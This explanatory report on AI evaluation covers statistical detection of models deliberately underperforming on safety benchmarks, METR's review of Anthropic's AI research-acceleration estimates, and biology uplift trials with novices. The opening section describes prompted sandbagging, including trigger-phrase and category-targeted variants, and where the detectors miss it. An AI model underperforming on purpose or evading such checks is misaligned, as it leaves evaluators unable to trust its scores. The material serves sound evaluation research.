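An outside auditor who can't see a model's reasoning may still find signs of underperformance in its answers. In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published their IRT analysis of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They found three abilities, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Together these explained 77% of the variation among the 134 models with complete scores, compared with 47% for a single ability. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01), so a model's record of refusing harmful requests doesn't help predict how truthful it will be.

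Person-fit statistics measure how surprising a set of answers is for a test taker of the estimated ability. Suppose an AI model's chances of success on four items are 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. The probability that it passes the two easy items and fails the two hard ones is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 52%. The probability that it fails the two easy items and passes the two hard ones is 0.04%. Both patterns give a score of two out of four and, in the Rasch model, the same ability estimate, but the second pattern is a reason to investigate.

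To test this, the researchers used system prompts (standing instructions to a model) to tell models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. Some prompts applied to every item, some only to the category of harm where the model was weakest, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers set the alarm to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. According to their summary, it caught 90% of the runs that targeted one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. The paper's introduction gives a more cautious figure of at least 80% for selective underperformance.

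The alarm worked less well when a model changed its behaviour on every item, because its answers then looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability. Comparing the model's ability, estimated from 40 items, with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these runs. Comparing individual answers with stored ones caught 94% to 97% of cases where the model underperformed uniformly or the provider had swapped it for another. Neither comparison is possible at a new model's first evaluation, because it has no earlier results, yet the release decision may depend on that evaluation.

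A flag also doesn't prove that a model is selectively underperforming. If 5% of models do this and the method catches 90% of them, only about a third of flagged models are underperforming, and the rest are false alarms from the other 95%.

The largest limitation is that every test case was a model following a prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect models trained to vary their behaviour to be harder to catch. The test cases also covered only models that acted more safely than usual on harmful requests, so the experiment did not show whether the method can detect a model that hides a technical skill by getting hard questions wrong. Such a model might produce an ordinary pattern of answers.

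### METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report

A dispute over how much AI speeds up AI research shows that a conclusion about harm can hold even while the capability behind it remains uncertain. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. The baseline was how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

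METR also saw the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR argued that "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of the result than "less than two".

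The numerical disagreement is tiny, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it matters because a reader of the public version could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review therefore supported the forecast of harm but left open whether the forecast of capability was too low.

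METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. In the main analysis of Anthropic's capability index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

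This assessment can't determine the error in the August claim because it covers October rather than July, and its baseline is an earlier period when AI was already helping rather than research without AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

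Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to METR's acceleration assessment by writing that many of its conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White defended the redactions as protecting information that could accelerate other developers, but accepted that they made METR's work hard to verify. The letter does not address METR's separate criticism of the August risk report.

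At least one outside forecast of the speed-up seems to have been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If he meant the quantity that METR estimated, the direction of his error is much more certain than its size, since his forecast was too low by 0.7 to 0.85 against METR's central figure of 2, but by at most 0.15 against 1.3.

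### A procedure for measuring the direction of error

One case can't show whether an evaluator's forecasts lean one way. The evaluator needs a record of many, collected in four steps.

1. **Record each forecast before the outcome is known.** Write down the target quantity, the date, the safeguards in place and a median, which is a value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Forecast capability and harm separately.
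2. **Vary the elicitation.** Test the system with several budgets and sets of tools, including the best that the attacker in the threat model could obtain. If success is still rising at the highest level, treat the result as a lower limit.
3. **Bracket the threat.** Use one test that is easier than the real task and one that is harder.
4. **Score the signs.** When an outcome arrives, subtract it from the forecast and count the positive and negative errors.

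For the break-in example, the easier test could be an undefended copy of a company network, and the harder one a network with better monitoring than most companies have. If the agent succeeds in 70% of attempts on the first and 10% on the second, its success rate against a typical company should lie between 10% and 70%. A third test of medium difficulty would narrow the range. The range holds only if the first test is easier for this kind of agent than breaking into a typical company's network and the second is harder, and a test that seems harder to people may not be harder for a model.

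A suitable harder test may not exist. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and that METR considered its measurements of Claude Mythos Preview unstable in that range. Without harder tasks, an evaluator can set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound.

### Testing the signs

Suppose an evaluator forecasts an agent's performance in 12 authorised break-in exercises at different companies, and the agent beats the forecast in 10. The evaluation then seems to understate capability. The sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the agent were equally likely to beat or fall short of each forecast.

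Of the 2^12 = 4,096 possible sequences of signs, 66 have exactly ten negative errors, 12 have eleven and one has twelve, so the probability of ten or more is 79/4,096, or 0.019. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, which is moderate evidence that the forecasts lean towards optimism. With nine negative errors, the p-value would have been 0.15.

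The calculation assumes that the 12 outcomes are independent. If they come from six pairs of nearly identical networks, and both errors in each pair have the same sign, the evidence is five negative errors out of six and p is 0.22. Results from one model on 12 similar tasks may contain even less information.

A large p-value doesn't show that the forecasts are balanced either. If an evaluation understated capability 70% of the time, a test on 12 outcomes would detect the bias at the usual 0.05 level only about a quarter of the time.

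The test also ignores the size of each error. Ten errors of −2 points and two of +30 points would give the same p-value, even though the forecasts would be 3.3 points too high on average. The evaluator should therefore publish the individual errors and examine the largest negative ones most closely.

### What the record leaves out

Sign tests work poorly for catastrophes. A correct forecast of a 1% chance per year will look too high in about 99 years out of 100, because no catastrophe happens in those years and 1% minus zero is positive. Ruling out a yearly chance of 1% at 95% confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI systems change every few months. Evaluators can collect outcomes much faster for intermediate steps, such as authorised break-ins or attacks that defenders blocked. These outcomes show whether the capability forecasts are biased, but the final step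 from capability to catastrophe remains largely unchecked.

Safeguards also make it harder to check a forecast against real-world outcomes. Suppose the forecast success rate for misuse attempts is 8%, and the developer responds by adding filters that stop 90% of otherwise successful attempts. If 1% of attempts then succeed, the original forecast was slightly too low, because the filters should have reduced 8% to 0.8%. Comparing the 1% directly with the 8% would make the forecast look eight times too high. Adjusting for the filters requires an independent estimate of how well they work, preferably from running the same attacks with and without them in a laboratory.

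Release decisions also determine which forecasts get tested, so nobody will learn whether the forecasts for withheld models were right. If a company releases only models with low estimated risk, some of those estimates will be low by chance. Underestimates will then outnumber overestimates among the released models, even if the evaluation is unbiased across all models.

An evaluator should report the capability and harm forecasts separately, each with its likely direction of error and the evidence for it. The report should also include the elicitation methods, the largest budget tried, whether the success rate was still rising at that budget, the results of the easier and harder tests, and the number of faulty runs found in the logs. It should list past forecasts too, including those whose outcomes are not yet known. For the agent in the budget example, the evaluator could write that it succeeded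 on 44% of tasks at $100 each and was still improving, so the figure is a lower limit for an attacker with more money. The evaluator should add that the tasks did not include detection by defenders, so the rate of successful real attacks could be much lower.

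## Biology benchmarks compared with laboratory trials

Researchers can test one step that would come before a biological attack by giving laboratory tasks to people without laboratory experience, letting half of these people use AI models, and counting how many succeed in each half. The difference measures uplift, the improvement in what people can do when they have an AI system. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind in 2025, soon after models had begun to beat virologists on a written test.

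### A higher score than 94% of virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. For each question, the test taker must select every correct statement from a list. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out an attack.

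According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This is a rank, so it doesn't show how often the model's advice is right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts averaged only 22% with 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a model could beat nearly all of them and still get most questions wrong.

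Whether models outperform experts also depends on the benchmark. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for several models, including o3, on two sets of questions. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, every model scored above the human average of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. o3 scored highest on both sets.

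### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

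The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but they had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial, because together they model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a relatively safe virus that can't replicate by itself. The table shows the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, with the core tasks marked.

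| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

Before the trial began, the researchers chose success at all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people in the model group and five in the internet group achieved it, so the trial found no significant benefit from the models.

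Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit. The model group succeeded about six days sooner, and its higher success rate was close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62% of the control group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because excluding people who dropped out can upset the balance that random assignment created.

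Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounts for this order, the probability that AI access helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

### What nine completions can show

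So few people finished that one or two could determine which group did better. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With about 75 people per group, the trial would then have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance of detecting that effect would require roughly 320 people per group.

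The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models multiplying it by about 2.6.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The analysis resembles a Rasch model with an added term for access to AI. Access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the probability of some benefit is about 86%. Much of the information comes from pipetting and cell culture, where many people succeeded, so the estimate is less informative about the tasks that stopped most participants.

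### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report these median forecasts for success at all three core tasks.

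| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.8** |

The overall forecast for the model group was 22 percentage points too high. The error is too large to be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the group's true success rate extends only to about 13%. The forecasters also expected models to raise the success rate by 15 points, but the data are consistent with a change of about −10 to +7 points.

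They may still have been right about the relative effect, because their ratio of 2.3 lies inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The virologists overestimated the novices most, but the virologists' ratio of 1.3 matches the combined analysis's 1.32 for the core tasks. Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. An outbreak counted as large if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

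### Novices working at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI access used models of the same generation as in the Active Site trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

On the VCT, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, models raised novices' score from 10% to 41%, while experts scored 31%. Novices with models did better than those with the internet alone on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so no one had to find it, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

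Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, a factor of about 3.4. The study's summary says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the summary's wording.

The sample was also small. Ten people answered all the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, and another 47 did the coding tasks.

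The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, contains a similar result for writing laboratory protocols. Non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as the internet group, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have, which is 2.7 times the success rate.

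Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also quotes the institute as saying it found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This does not necessarily conflict with the Active Site trial. Some novices in that trial succeeded without any model, so the institute's finding shows uplift only if fewer people succeed without one. The institute said it aimed to publish more of these results.

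### The gap as a linking problem

A high benchmark score and a disappointing trial do not contradict each other, because they measure different things.

| | VCT result for o3 | Computer study | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test taker | A model alone | A novice with several models | A novice with several models |
| Tasks | Written questions | Written questions and coding | Hands-on laboratory work |
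| Success | Choosing every correct statement | A correct answer or design | A physical product that passes inspection |
| Comparison | Virologists | Novices without models | Novices without models |

The benchmark and the trial differ in every row, so an evaluator can use one to predict the other but can't equate them. The computer study shares some features with each, which helps locate the loss.

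On some tests, scores were lower when a person used a model than when the model worked alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the corresponding scores were 61% and 42%. On the pathogen test, novices with models did as well as the average model alone. ChatBench found a similar drop when people used chatbots to answer general-knowledge questions.

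Moving from the computer to the laboratory seems to have reduced the benefit further. Models multiplied novices' odds of success by 4.16 in the computer study (interval 2.6 to 6.9), but only by about 1.8 for cell culture (interval about 0.9 to 3.5), the core laboratory task with the clearest benefit. The two intervals overlap. The studies also recruited different people, so the change of tasks may not explain the whole difference.

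Even a precise comparison would give only one data point, because both studies used mid-2025 models. An evaluator couldn't use it to estimate how much another ten points on the VCT would add to laboratory success. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the Active Site trial, suggests running such trials every six months. It puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place.

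An evaluator could therefore get three data points from a single trial by comparing weak, medium and strong models. Each group would need hundreds of people if the trial measured whether participants completed all the core tasks, but far fewer if it measured intermediate steps that about half of them complete.

### Wrong advice and newer models

Later, better models should help more if the novices failed because the models gave them bad advice, but better written advice may not help much if the novices lacked manual skill.

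In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They studied the chat records and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task, which begins with planning that people can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used a workable plan in their last attempt.

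Twelve people completed the task, which is 16% of the group but 41% of those with a workable plan. If all 60 people who requested materials had found a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with poorly written questions. This makes greater uplift plausible, and the forecasters who expected a success rate of only 7% with 2026 models did not have this evidence. But the evidence covers only the models' answers, so another trial is needed to measure how many more people would succeed.

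A related dispute concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks, that expert judgement takes years, and that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. The trial supports the first point for cell culture, where 55% of the internet group succeeded without teachers or AI models. Success rates on the other core tasks were low, so eight weeks of unsupervised practice were not enough for most participants to learn them.

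In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require AI agents to interpret raw experimental data. Existing tests often use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be clearer than what a scientist sees on an ordinary day. The new tasks reduce one difference between benchmarks and laboratory trials, but they still test the agent alone, not a novice working with it.

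### Did the benchmark overstate the risk?

Forecasts based on benchmark results were too high for novices using mid-2025 models. The forecasters treated expert-level answers on the VCT as evidence that beginners could do the work, although the test does not measure what novices can do.

It is harder to say whether the benchmark overstated the risk from real attackers, because the trial was easier than an attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a laboratory and materials, and their tasks were separate and partly simplified. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask other people for help, and were still learning to use the models. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The trial's results therefore don't reliably set an upper or lower limit on what an attacker could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them as a worst-case estimate.

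Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training can ask better questions, notice wrong answers and use a model to get past a particular obstacle. Such people may benefit from a model well before novices do, so a policy triggered by novice uplift could take effect too late. Past attackers had relevant training. Trained scientists worked in the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the FBI concluded that a government biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

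The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber specialists. If a country has 300 million people and 200,000 of them have doctorates in biology, there are about 1,500 other people for each specialist. If malicious intent is equally common in both groups, the non-specialists pose as much total risk as the specialists even when each is only 1/1,500 as likely to succeed. Assessing this argument requires an estimate of how likely novices are to succeed, which the Active Site trial begins to provide. The trial can't provide the same estimate for trained people, which is needed to assess the case for studying experts.

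METR calls for trials with experts to begin now, although they are harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task. Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do, so two random groups of 30 could easily be unequal. A counterbalanced design would reduce this problem, because researchers could compare each expert's results on similar harmless tasks with and without a model.
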